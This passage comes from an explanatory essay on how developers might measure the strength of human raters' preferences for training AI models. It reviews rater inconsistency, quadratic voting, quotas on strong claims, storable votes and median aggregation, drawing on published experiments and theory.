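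Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated in PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Neither figure is a clean error rate. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. In most of the others, the chatbot had replied differently to the same prompt, and a rater may reasonably score two replies differently. Requiring the same chatbot as well as identical answers left 44 cases, which Ghafouri and colleagues sorted into absent opinions, preferences formed on the spot and other categories. They sorted by judgment, partly according to whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference, so it is unsurprising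 that all 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk were classed as absent opinions. Because the 44 cases include only inconsistent ratings, they can't show how common such ratings are.

PluriHarms gives better evidence that wording affects scores. About 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts that included seven similar pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. On these, a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases, but by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for a pair about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for the reactor pair, with the third pair in between.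 In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly worse, but in 8% of cases raters scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse, so some of these differences may be sincere disagreement with that researcher.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that 18.6% of majority harm labels flipped when they removed inconsistent raters, but they defined "inconsistent" differently, and nobody rated the same prompt twice. They sorted prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm, measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to the scores. But a theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them will also have a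 high ratio.

Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm score was above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The headline figure of 18.6% presumably comes from either 17 flips among about 91 prompts or another way of counting flips. The two halves differ by 13 points on average, so some prompts with scores near 50 were bound to change label. The flips show that the choice of raters affects the labels, but they don't show which half is right. Age, education, politics and the other traits examined predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not have used them to screen for it when hiring.

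These findings carry over only partly to prices. *PluriHarms* (2026) notes that its raters were all based in the United States and judged prompts in English, not a model's answers. Scoring one item on a scale of 100 may also be harder than comparing two answers. And prices don't have to be precise to be useful. If a rater would pay $8 for a safety correction one week and $3 the next, both are far above the 10 cents they would pay for nicer wording. Small differences are much less trustworthy, and a developer would be unwise to base any decision on a gap between $1.00 and $1.30.

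Developers can measure this cheaply by having raters repeat some items. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 project. The same check would work for prices. The spread between a rater's first and second price for the same item would show how large a difference in price has to be to be meaningful. Whitfill and Slocum report agreement between raters but no repeats by the same rater, so the stability of the prices in CardinalPrefs is unknown.

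## Giving raters a budget and setting the price of a vote

A rater who can put a consistent number on a preference may still inflate it if there is no penalty for doing so, and Whitfill and Slocum's raters faced none. Under a budget, raters buy votes with limited credits, so putting more weight on one comparison leaves less for the others. A quota on strong claims has a similar but cruder effect. How well a budget works depends on the price of a vote.

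### What a self-interested rater buys

Suppose a rater has 82 credits and four comparisons. Her preference gap is 8 for a correct medication dose over a wrong one and 4 for a clear answer about a landlord's deposit over a muddled one. It is 1 for the better of two cover letters and 1 for the better of two birthday poems. Assume for now that every vote moves the model towards her preferred answer by the same small amount, p, whichever comparison she spends it on. If she casts v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ votes, her benefit is

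p × (8v₁ + 4v₂ + v₃ + v₄)

If each vote uses one credit, a credit brings her 8p on the dose, 4p on the deposit and p on either of the others. The eighty-second vote on the dose brings her as much as the first, so she puts all 82 there. Her votes then show only which comparison she cares about most, since she would vote the same way if the deposit had a gap of 7.9 instead of 4.

Quadratic voting charges v² credits for v votes on one comparison. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second another 3 and the third another 5, so at some point the next vote on the dose is worse value than a vote elsewhere. To find that point, write λ for the benefit that one more credit would bring her. At the best allocation, a little more spending on any comparison brings the same benefit per credit. Since the cost v² rises at a rate of 2v, this means

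p × gap = λ × 2v, so v = (p / 2λ) × gap

The factor p / 2λ is the same for all four comparisons, so her votes are proportional to her gaps. She casts 8, 4, 1 and 1 votes, which uses her whole budget (8² + 4² + 1² + 1² = 82) and gives a benefit of 82p. Spending all of it on the dose comparison would give her about 9.1 votes and a benefit of 72p, while splitting it equally across the four would give a benefit of 63p.

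Other prices give her a reason to distort her answers. If v votes cost v to the power k, with k above 1, the same calculation makes her votes proportional to the gap to the power 1 / (k − 1):

| Cost of v votes | Dose (gap 8) | Deposit (gap 4) | Cover letter (gap 1) | Poem (gap 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v^1.5 | 17.4 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| v² | 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| v³ | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

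*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) points out that only a quadratic price gives votes in proportion to values, because only quadratic functions have linear derivatives. A price between linear and quadratic exaggerates the differences between values, and a price steeper than quadratic flattens them.

### Honesty depends on equal influence

The assumption that every vote has the same influence can easily fail, for example when a developer counts each vote as one click in fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model. If the model can score each pair freely, the gap between the fitted scores of A and B is the logarithm of the ratio of votes for A to votes for B. Suppose other raters have cast 800 votes for the correct dose, but only 100 for the answer she prefers in each of the other comparisons. One more vote then raises the gap by about 1/800 for the dose and 1/100 for any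 other comparison, so a vote on the dose has one eighth of the influence of a vote elsewhere.

The rater should now act as if her gap on the dose were 1 instead of 8. With effective gaps of 1, 4, 1 and 1, her best votes are about 2.1, 8.3, 2.1 and 2.1. They bring her about 39 units of benefit, compared with 26 for the honest votes of 8, 4, 1 and 1. Anyone reading her votes would conclude that the deposit matters to her four times as much as the dose, when it actually matters half as much.

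Raters usually can't see each other's votes, and a developer should keep it that way. But a rater can still guess that nearly everybody will reject a dangerous dose, and so save votes for other comparisons. If all raters do this, the dose comparison gets few votes. That does little harm when the developer settles each comparison separately, since the correct dose still wins. It does more harm when training trades some prompts off against others, because the dose then carries a quarter of the deposit's weight.

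The developer can reduce the problem by adding up signed votes, positive for A and negative for B, and training the reward model to match the totals. Each vote then moves a total by one, whatever other raters do. Votes still have somewhat unequal effects on the model's behaviour, because the last step of training changes it most when two answers have similar scores. In the idealised solution with β = 1 and two answers that started out equally likely, raising the score gap from 0 to 0.1 makes the higher-scoring answer 2.5 percentage points more likely, while raising it from 3 to 3.1 adds only 0.4 points. If the developer keeps only the winner of each comparison, votes matter only where the result is close.

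### What a budget hides

Suppose a second rater has gaps a tenth as large, at 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Each vote brings him a tenth of the benefit it brings the first rater, but so does every alternative use of a credit, so he also casts 8, 4, 1 and 1 votes. Votes cast under a budget therefore measure how strongly a rater feels about one comparison relative to the others in the batch, but not how strongly he feels overall.

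Suppose the second rater prefers the opposite answer in all four comparisons. The two raters' votes cancel out in every comparison, although the first rater has ten times as much at stake. Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to divide each rater's prices by their standard deviation has much the same effect. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) raises the problem for surveys, where two people may each spend 9 credits on a policy without caring about it equally.

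Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the feedback. On Coyne's authority account, where raters act as a small legislature, equal budgets may be what a developer wants, because nobody gains power by caring more about everything. For a developer maximising utilitarian welfare, equal budgets lose information about who cares more. They also make a rater's influence depend on the batch, since someone who receives four trivial comparisons will spend all 82 credits on them.

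### Why large groups choose well when votes cost money

Charging money solves the second rater's problem in principle. Lalley and Weyl study a group choosing between two options. Each person places a private value on getting their preferred option and can buy v votes for v² dollars. There is no budget, and people keep whatever money they don't spend on votes. Someone with a tenth as much at stake therefore buys roughly a tenth as many votes, provided a dollar is worth the same to everyone.

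Lalley and Weyl measure inefficiency on a scale from 0, where the group always gets the option with the higher total value, to 1, where it never does. They prove that expected inefficiency approaches 0 as the group grows. They assume that people's values are drawn independently from one bounded distribution that everyone knows, and that people vote in equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing their own strategy.

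The proof is harder than the four-comparison calculation suggests, because people don't have exactly equal influence even in this setting. Lalley and Weyl show that influence is nearly equal for everyone except, in some cases, those with extreme values. When the two options are evenly matched on average, a person with value u buys about

u / (2^(3/4) × √σ × (π(N − 1))^(1/4))

votes, where σ is the standard deviation of the values. If σ is 1, someone with a value of $1 buys about 0.14 votes in a group of 101 and pays 2 cents. In a group of 10,001 the same person buys 0.045 votes and pays a fifth of a cent.

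When one option is ahead on average, its supporters expect to win and buy few votes, so the vote total stays modest. If the outcome depends sharply enough on that total, a voter with an extreme preference for the losing option may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that a group of N raters contains such a voter falls roughly as 1/N, so it approaches zero as the group grows, but a developer with 30 raters can't rely on that.

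In *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, Kaplow and Kominers (2017) doubt that people would vote this way. They expect social and psychological forces to determine most behaviour, and it is hard to imagine anyone working out their influence to save a fraction of a cent. *Quadratic Voting with Asymmetric Information about Policy Effects* (Liang, 2020), a trial registration, states that quadratic voting can also remain inefficient in large populations when people's values are interdependent. Raters' values probably are interdependent, since raters often read the same guidelines and may share mistaken beliefs.

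### What changes with fixed credits and many questions

A developer who hands out credits departs from this model because the credits are worthless afterwards and raters face many questions instead of one. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) present what they describe as the first formal model with both a fixed budget and several outcomes. Each voter has B credits, the squares of their votes can't add up to more than B, and the outcome with the most votes wins. The model still covers only one election with one winner. Spreading a budget over separate comparisons is closer to an earlier proposal to give citizens credits for a series of referendums, which Georgescu and colleagues say nobody had analysed rigorously.

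They argue that results from the money version carry over as the population grows. In that version, each person spends less as the group gets larger, so even a small budget is eventually enough for everybody. But people spend little because they can keep the money they have left, whereas a rater whose credits expire will spend them all, however large the group.

Equal budgets can make the wrong side win, as the two raters from before show. Suppose 40% of the pool have gaps of 8, 4, 1 and 1, and the other 60% prefer the opposite answers with gaps a tenth as large. On the dose question, the average gap is 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 2.7 in favour of the 40%. With equal budgets, raters in both groups cast 8 votes each, so the average vote is 1.6 in favour of the 60%. Adding more raters in the same proportions does not change that average. A fixed budget is therefore efficient only if raters have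 similar amounts at stake overall, at least on average on each side of a question.

Georgescu and colleagues also show that quadratic voting with several outcomes isn't strategyproof, with or without a budget. A voter can sometimes gain by giving another outcome more votes than they give their favourite. This is a reason to have raters divide credits between two answers to the same prompt rather than among three or more.

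### Splitting accounts and trading votes

A price that rises with each vote rewards people who can spread their votes over several accounts. Under quadratic pricing, casting 8 votes from one account costs 64 credits, but casting 2 from each of four accounts costs only 16 in total. Splitting votes evenly across k accounts divides the cost by k. With a linear price, splitting does not change the total cost.

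When each account gets a fixed budget, extra accounts also bring extra credits. A rater with four accounts of 82 credits each can cast 32, 16, 4 and 4 votes. Even if the four accounts had to share the original 82 credits, with 20.5 each, they could cast 16, 8, 2 and 2 votes in total, twice as many as an honest rater with one account. A developer who uses quadratic prices needs to be sure that each account belongs to a different person.

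Real people can get the same discount by cooperating. Georgescu and colleagues describe two methods that leave the vote totals unchanged, so the result gives no sign of them:

- **Cancelling opposed votes.** In their example, five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 on the same outcome. The total is 3, and together they pay 157 credits. If the opposed votes cancel first, the five can cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead. The total is still 3, but the cost is 5 credits.
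- **Swapping votes on the same side.** Suppose one rater casts 8 votes on the dose and 4 on the deposit, and another casts 4 and 8. Each pays 80 credits. If each moves two votes from their stronger preference to the other's, both cast 6 and 6 and pay 72.

Georgescu and colleagues count the saved credits as the benefit of colluding. With a fixed budget, raters benefit from these credits only if they spend them on other comparisons, where they would gain weight at the expense of people outside the arrangement. The swap also makes both raters appear to care equally about the dose and the deposit, when neither does.

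The main defence is secrecy, since a rater who can't prove how they voted can't be held to a deal. But a screenshot would be enough proof unless raters can change their votes afterwards. Having many raters also helps. Georgescu and colleagues cite earlier work by Weyl, which found that a coalition has to be fairly large to spoil the result. They give the square root of the population as an example, which would be around 6,000 people for California but only 20 for a pool of 400 raters, few enough to organise in one office or group chat.

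### How people spend credits in surveys

Most evidence on how people use quadratic voting comes from surveys about public policy. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (*Quadratic voting in the wild*, 2017) asked registered US voters about ten proposals, such as raising the minimum wage. They randomly assigned 1,095 people to a seven-point Likert scale from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor", 1,048 to quadratic voting with 100 credits, and 1,055 to both, with the scale first.

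People who used only quadratic voting spent 132 seconds voting, against 102 for the scale, and made five revisions on average instead of one. Quarfoot and colleagues read the revisions as a sign of thought. Some of them must simply be bookkeeping, because a person who runs out of credits has to go back and take votes away from something. Among those who used both methods, the share who gave strong answers on at least eight of the ten proposals fell from 13.1% on the scale to 7.2% with credits. (They defined strong as the end of the scale, or at least three votes.)

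Quarfoot and colleagues also asked people which issues they wanted more information about in order to take action. People made this request with 42.3% of the answers strongly in favour on the scale and 42.8% of those under quadratic voting. The scale put all these answers in one category, but quadratic voting separated them by number of votes, and people who cast three votes were less likely to ask for information than those who cast four, five or more.

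Fewer people than expected cast zero votes on a proposal, and Quarfoot and colleagues suspect that some voted on issues they were neutral about just to use up their credits. In the four-comparison example, a rater with 83 credits would have one left over, enough for a first vote on something she has no opinion about. Since some raters have no opinion on routine replies, a developer should let them leave credits unspent and tell them that this is normal. People also enjoyed quadratic voting slightly less than the scale, rating the experience 7.9 out of 10 against 8.5.

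Cavaillé and colleagues used a more demanding test of whether votes reflect how much people care. In 2018, they surveyed 3,551 US citizens using one of three methods for each person: a Likert scale, the same scale plus a question about how important each issue was to them, or quadratic voting. Respondents then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to give to groups campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, some of them could also write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage.

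Quadratic voting tracked this behaviour most consistently. In the first round, its answers were significantly more strongly related to donations than the scale's were. In the second round, the estimated relationships were at least twice as strong for quadratic voting as for the scale alone, and at most one and a half times as strong for the scale with the importance question. However, that round was too small to establish a difference between quadratic voting and the scale with the importance question.

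These comparisons measure how much behaviour changes from the bottom of each scale to the top. That figure can be larger simply because fewer people choose the extremes, even if the answers don't predict any individual's behaviour better. Cavaillé and colleagues note that the noise grew along with the signal. They also found that 6% of people dropped out under quadratic voting, compared with 1% without it. The importance question took about as long to answer as quadratic voting and didn't need the 90-second training video, so a developer could sensibly try it first.

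It is less clear whether people need the quadratic price or just the budget. Cheng, Li and colleagues ran two experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for *I can show what I really like* (2021), one about which social causes deserve government spending and one about video quality. After the survey, each person said how they would divide any donation among the same options if they won a $35 prize. According to Crowd Dynamics Lab's *In a nutshell* (2022), a summary by the same team, quadratic votes matched the donations better than Likert answers did, and medium and large budgets worked better than small ones. The donation task may have favoured quadratic voting because both ask people to divide a limited sum.

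In a third experiment, the team tried a linear price with a budget, then a quadratic price without one. Neither did significantly better than the Likert scale. The team concludes that the budget and the quadratic price are both necessary. However, it calls these results preliminary, and failing to find a significant difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Other research on linear budgets is mixed. Quarfoot and colleagues cite a study in which linear budgets led people to concentrate on one or two issues, as the theory predicts. But people don't seem to find these budgets restrictive. In *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting* (2023), 27 students rated how well two methods let them express their preferences. Cumulative voting, which amounts to voting with a linear price, scored 7.63 out of 10, and ranking the options scored 6.06. The students didn't rate quadratic voting.

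Long ballots are a further difficulty. Quadratic voting has been used on ballots with many options, including 107 bills in Colorado's House of Representatives and 136 proposals at a hackathon in Taiwan, both in 2019. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 41 people vote in a lab on either 6 or 24 options. Half the conditions used a plain list, and the other half had people first sort the options into positive, neutral and negative. With sorting, people spent more time on each option and jumped around the list less, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as deeper engagement. Each condition had only about ten people, and a survey option takes far less reading than two chatbot replies. A developer would probably do better to give raters a small budget for every ten comparisons than a large one for several hundred.

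### Votes on how an AI model should behave

No published RLHF run appears to have used quadratic voting. The closest study, *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), used it to ask people how a model should change rather than to compare outputs for training. The researchers showed 114 US internet users a language model's summary of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. After discussing it with an AI system and with each other, participants divided tokens among four options: keep the current model, provide more specific facts, add a way for users to give feedback, or analyse the speakers' emotions.

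Half the groups used quadratic voting and half used a linear rule, which Sharma and colleagues call "weighted" in some places and "ranked" in others. Under each rule, participants in one group had equal numbers of tokens, while in the other group 20% of participants held 80% of them.

| Rule | Tokens | People | Satisfaction (out of 5) | Mean share of tokens on "more specific facts" | Standard deviation of that share |
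|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Equal | 29 | 3.89 | 43% | 34 points |
| Quadratic | 20/80 | 30 | 4.17 | 33% | 23 points |
| Linear | Equal | 27 | 3.96 | 39% | 23 points |
| Linear | 20/80 | 28 | 3.93 | 40% | 27 points |

Satisfaction hardly differed between the two rules, averaging 4.03 for quadratic voting and 3.94 for the linear rule when weighted by group size. The least satisfied group used quadratic voting with equal tokens, but Sharma and colleagues report that quadratic voting and equal tokens reduced people's worries about unexpected outcomes. All four groups gave the most tokens to more specific facts, so the choice of rule didn't change the winner.

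The spread of the token shares is more informative about incentives. In theory, the best strategy under the linear rule is to put all of one's tokens on one option. If everyone had done that, a mean share of 39% would come with a standard deviation of about 49 points. The actual standard deviation was 23 points, so most people must have divided their tokens. They voted only once, in an experiment that paid everyone $30, so they had little reason to look for the best strategy. Raters who spend credits every working day and care about the result would have more time to find it.

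## Limiting how often a rater may claim a strong preference

A quota limits exaggeration without credits or prices. The rater marks each preference as strong or weak, and the developer limits how many she may mark as strong. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved the central result on such limits in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2007). When people face many similar but unconnected decisions, a quota on each kind of report can make almost complete honesty an equilibrium. Comparisons used to train one reward model are connected, so the result applies to them only in part.

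### Why a rater saves her strong claims

Jackson and Sonnenschein begin with two people choosing between two options, here answers A and B. Each person privately knows their preference gap in favour of A, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The developer wants the answer with the higher total value and tosses a coin if the two gaps cancel out.

If there is only one decision, a rater who prefers A should always report 2. If her partner is honest, A wins 87.5% of the time when she reports 2 and 62.5% when she reports 1. When both raters exaggerate, their reports no longer show how strong their preferences are, and the rule becomes a majority vote with a coin toss for ties.

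The linking mechanism combines K decisions of this kind:

1. The developer works out how often each gap should occur. In this example, each of the four values should occur in a quarter of the decisions.
2. Each rater reports a gap for every decision and has to use each value exactly K/4 times.
3. The developer applies the original rule to each decision separately, as if all the reports were true.

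Suppose a rater prefers A in two comparisons, with a gap of 2 in the first and 1 in the second, and has one report of 2 and one of 1 left. Honest reports bring her an expected benefit of 2 × 87.5% + 1 × 62.5%, or 2.375. Swapping them would bring her 2.125, and reporting 2 both times would bring her 2.625, but the quota rules out the second option. Reporting 2 instead of 1 raises her chance of winning by 25 percentage points in either comparison, so she gains more by reporting 2 where winning matters more to her.

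This argument works in general only if the developer's rule is ex ante Pareto efficient, meaning that no other rule would raise one person's expected utility without lowering someone else's, judged before anyone knows their own preferences. Suppose a rater could gain by swapping reports between decisions. The swap wouldn't change how often she makes each report, so everyone else's expected results would stay the same. The developer could then have built the swap into the rule and made her better off without making anyone else worse off, so the original rule wasn't efficient.

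### How many misstatements a quota forces

An honest rater's preferences won't always match the quota. Suppose each of her preferences has a 50% chance of being strong, independently of the others, and the quota requires her to mark exactly half as strong. Out of 100 preferences, she will have 50 strong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If she has 54, she has to mark four of them as weak. If she has 46, she has to mark four weak ones as strong. The average number of forced misstatements is about 0.4 × √K:

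| Comparisons under one quota | Average misstatements | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 100 | 4 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |

Jackson and Sonnenschein find that this pattern holds in general, and that the share of misstatements falls roughly in proportion to 1/√K. For bargaining between two people, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a mechanism that allows slightly richer reports and makes the losses shrink exponentially.

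One large quota is therefore better than many small ones. If a developer divides 10,000 comparisons into 100 batches and sets a separate quota for each, a rater will make about 400 forced misstatements instead of 40.

When comparisons arrive one at a time, most misstatements come at the end, because a rater who has used up her strong claims has to mark everything else as weak. Jackson and Sonnenschein extend their result to decisions spread over time, but only for people who care nearly as much about later decisions as earlier ones. A rater who might quit partway through has a reason to use her strong claims early. Letting raters revise their labels until the batch closes would help with both problems.

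### The theorem and its 2022 correction

The theorem covers any finite set of options and preference types, and any ex ante efficient rule. For every K, there is an equilibrium in which everyone is "approximately truthful". As K grows, the chance that any particular decision differs from what the rule would have chosen with full information approaches zero. People's expected utilities approach the intended level in every other equilibrium too, so the developer doesn't have to worry about which one they reach. The possible gain from collusion also vanishes. The theorem doesn't require payments or a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

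This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness, because a rater may sometimes do better by misreporting, depending on what the others do. But if she is approximately truthful, she is guaranteed close to the intended utility whatever they do.

Jackson and Sonnenschein originally called a strategy approximately truthful if it contained as few lies as the quota allowed. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"*, show that an equilibrium in such strategies doesn't always exist. Their counterexample has one person, three decisions and three types of preference. For example, suppose a rater is choosing the tone of three letters and has to ask for formal, friendly and terse once each, but she actually wants formal, formal and friendly.

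She could satisfy the quota with one lie by asking for terse instead of formal on either of the first two letters. But suppose she values the right tone at 3, most wrong tones at 2, and a terse version of a letter that should be formal at −10. Either way, one lie gives her a total of −4. Asking for formal, friendly and terse takes two lies but gives her 7, so she prefers to lie twice.

With m types of preference, the corrected definition allows a rater to tell up to m − 1 times as many lies as the quota forces. With only two types, strong and weak, the definition doesn't change, so the figures in the table still hold. With the four gaps in the voting example, a quota forces about 7 lies on average in 100 comparisons and about 69 in 10,000, while the new definition allows about 21 and 207. The share of lies still approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows, and Ball and colleagues confirm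 that the theorem holds with the looser definition. In practice, though, each extra level of strength leaves room for more lies, which is a reason to keep the scale short.

### A quota in the laboratory

Engelmann and Grimm (2008), in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, tested a quota in a game where two players always wanted opposite outcomes. In each of 40 rounds, winning was worth 60 pence to a player with a strong preference and 30 pence to one with a weak preference. Strong and weak preferences were equally likely, and each player knew only their own. Whoever claimed the stronger preference won, and a coin toss broke ties.

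Two honest players could expect 26.25 pence each per round, compared with 22.5 pence each if both always claimed "strong". But a player who exaggerated against an honest partner could expect 33.75 pence, leaving the partner with 15. With changing partners and no quota, people overwhelmingly exaggerated. When Engelmann and Grimm allowed at most 20 strong claims over the 40 rounds, the group achieved nearly all the possible efficiency gains. Almost everyone used all 20 claims, so the cap worked much like an exact quota.

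Each of these two groups had only 24 people, and the game assigned them their preferences as sums of money. Raters of AI outputs have to work out for themselves how strongly they prefer an answer, which is harder, so the experiment is better evidence about incentives than about the accuracy of raters' judgments.

### Storing votes for later decisions

Raters can be given a stock of votes instead of strong and weak labels. Under storable votes, a system proposed by the economist Alessandra Casella, people vote on a series of yes-or-no decisions and can save votes for later. They know how much they care about the current decision but not about future ones. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested a version in which everyone had one regular vote per decision, plus two or three bonus votes to use whenever they liked. Each extra vote uses one bonus vote,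 whereas under quadratic voting each additional vote on a decision uses more credits than the last.

In equilibrium, people cast more votes on decisions they care more about, and the cut-offs for casting more votes depend on how many everyone has left. In the simplest case, two people face two decisions with two bonus votes each, and a decision can be worth up to 100 to each person. Each should use both bonus votes on the first decision if it is worth more than 50 to them, and save both if it is worth less.

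Casella and colleagues had 182 students use storable votes in groups of two, three or six. In every session with two decisions, more than half the students cast more votes when more was at stake, with exceptions in fewer than 10% of their choices. Few used the equilibrium cut-offs, but the groups did about as well as theory predicted. Casella and colleagues scored outcomes from 0, for tossing a coin whenever people disagreed, to 100, for always choosing the side with more at stake in total. Storable votes scored 38 points higher than ordinary voting for groups of two and 4 points higher for groups of six, but 3 points lower for groups of three.

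Ordinary voting works fairly well with three people because they can't tie. Storable votes can do worse in a short series of decisions, since someone who has saved their bonus votes can outvote the other two on the last decision even if they hardly care about it. A developer who assigns three raters to each comparison should therefore avoid very short batches. Theory predicts that storable votes do better than ordinary voting once the group is large enough, whether its size is odd or even.

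In a less artificial test, Casella and Sanchez (*Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, 2018) asked Californians on Mechanical Turk about four proposals being prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Both voting methods produced higher welfare than majority voting and let minorities win on some issues.

### Dividing votes across known issues

When raters can see a whole batch before answering, their task is closer to qualitative voting, in which people know their preferences on every issue and divide a stock of votes among the issues at once. Hortala-Vallve (2006), in *Qualitative voting*, proves that this is the best rule compatible with people's incentives when two voters face two issues and the strengths of their preferences are independent and uniformly distributed. The result extends to three voters if their preferences differ enough between the issues.

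With two issues and an opponent who wants the opposite on both, the equilibrium strategy is for a voter to put every vote on the issue they care about more. With six issues, voters should usually spread their votes, because the opponent probably cares most about something else and a few votes may be enough to win.

*A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict* (Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer, 2009) tested these predictions on 162 students over 50 rounds. In each round, two students with opposite wishes each divided six votes among two, three or six issues. The values of the issues added up to 600 euro cents for each student. The table gives the results on a scale where 0 is a coin toss on every issue and 100 is the highest possible total value. The last column shows the calculated result if students had ranked the issues honestly and each issue had gone to whoever ranked it higher.

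| Issues | Equilibrium prediction | Students' score | Honest ranking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 80 | 74 |
| 3 | 97 | 87 | 84 |
| 6 | 98 | 90 | 93 |

The students did well without voting in proportion to their preferences. With two issues, 40% played the equilibrium strategy in the first round and nearly 90% did in the last. Under that strategy, someone who valued the issues at 350 and 250 cents would cast six votes on the first and none on the second, as would someone who valued them at 550 and 50.

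That does little harm if the votes only have to settle the two issues. It matters more if a developer trains a reward model on the votes as measures of preference strength, because the model would learn that the first person doesn't care about the second issue at all. Good group decisions therefore don't show that the votes are good training labels. The last column also suggests that ranking a few comparisons by importance might work nearly as well as dividing votes, although raters might not rank them honestly.

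### Connected comparisons and shared features

Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that a person's total utility is the sum of the utilities from separate decisions, and in their mechanism each report affects only the decision it is about. But a reward model learns features that many answers share, so a label on one comparison can change the scores of answers in other comparisons.

Suppose a rater compares a warm answer with a brief one twice, once for a question about a bereavement and once for a question about a coding error. She prefers warmth by 3 in the first comparison and brevity by 1 in the second. Her quota allows one strong claim, which counts as 3, and one weak claim, which counts as 1. For simplicity, assume the reward model gives warmth a single weight, equal to the average of her two reports. If she reports honestly, the weight is (3 − 1) / 2, or 1. If she instead claims a weak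 preference for warmth in the coding comparison, the weight is (3 + 1) / 2, or 2.

More warmth helps her on bereavement three times as much as it hurts her on coding, so her net benefit is twice the weight, and the lie raises it from 2 to 4. Her truthful reports and her false ones each contain one strong and one weak claim, so the quota doesn't prevent the lie. A real reward model can learn to treat the two subjects differently, which would weaken her incentive to lie. But developers train reward models to generalise from one comparison to others, so some of the incentive will remain.

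The theorem also requires preferences to be independent across decisions. A rater who cares about medical accuracy will probably care about it in every medical comparison, so her strong preferences come in groups. If 100 comparisons fall into 10 groups of 10, and each group is all strong or all weak with equal probability, a 50% quota forces her to misstate about 12 preferences on average, compared with about 4 if they were independent. Sampling prompts from a wide range of subjects would reduce this problem.

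Agreement between raters also causes problems. For three or more people, Jackson and Sonnenschein add a check against collusion. If a group's reports match another person's in ways that independent preferences wouldn't explain, the mechanism replaces the group's reports with random ones. Honest raters who all recognise a dangerous medication dose could fail this check, so a developer would have to leave the check out and lose the guarantee that depends on it. A rater who expects everyone else to reject the dangerous dose can also save her strong claim for a closer comparison, as she would save votes under a quadratic price.

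Finally, the developer has to know how often each rater has a strong preference. Asking raters isn't reliable because, as Engelmann and Grimm point out, people can get a more generous quota by claiming to care about almost everything. But the same quota won't fit every rater. If one rater feels strongly about 30% of comparisons and another about 70%, a 50% quota makes each of them misstate how strongly they feel about 20 or so in every 100, and larger batches don't reduce that share. The same happens if the tasks change and the quota doesn't.

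A developer can partly avoid this problem by asking raters to mark the half of the batch that matters most to them. Each rater can then answer truthfully, whatever their overall level of concern. The labels only rank preferences within each rater, so the developer shouldn't treat one rater's "strong" as equal to another's.

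## How one rater can steer the result, and the median as a defence

Budgets and quotas limit how much weight a rater can claim, but how far she can move the result with that weight depends on how the developer combines the reports. Suppose three raters are choosing how formal a model should be and want settings of 2, 4 and 9. The mean is 5. If the third rater reports 21 instead of 9, the mean becomes 9, which is the setting she wants. The median, or middle report, is 4 in both cases. She could change it only by reporting less than 4, which would move the result further from 9. The median is strategyproof here as long as each rater likes a setting less the further it is from her ideal.

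Limiting the scale doesn't make the mean strategyproof. Suppose three raters want scores of 2, 4 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rater who wants 9 reports 10, the rater who wants 2 reports 0, and the rater who wants 4 reports 2, which makes the mean exactly 4. None of them can do better by changing only their own report. The result is reasonable, but all three reports are false, so a developer would learn very little from them about what each rater wants.

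Puppe and Rollmann (2021) compared the two rules in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. Groups of five divided a budget among three public projects, and each person was assigned an ideal division to aim for. Under the mean, people voted for extreme divisions when it was easy to see that this was their best strategy. Under a version of the median, honest votes were more common, though still rarer than expected from theory. Average welfare was significantly higher under the median, even though many people voted dishonestly.

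### One rater against the rest

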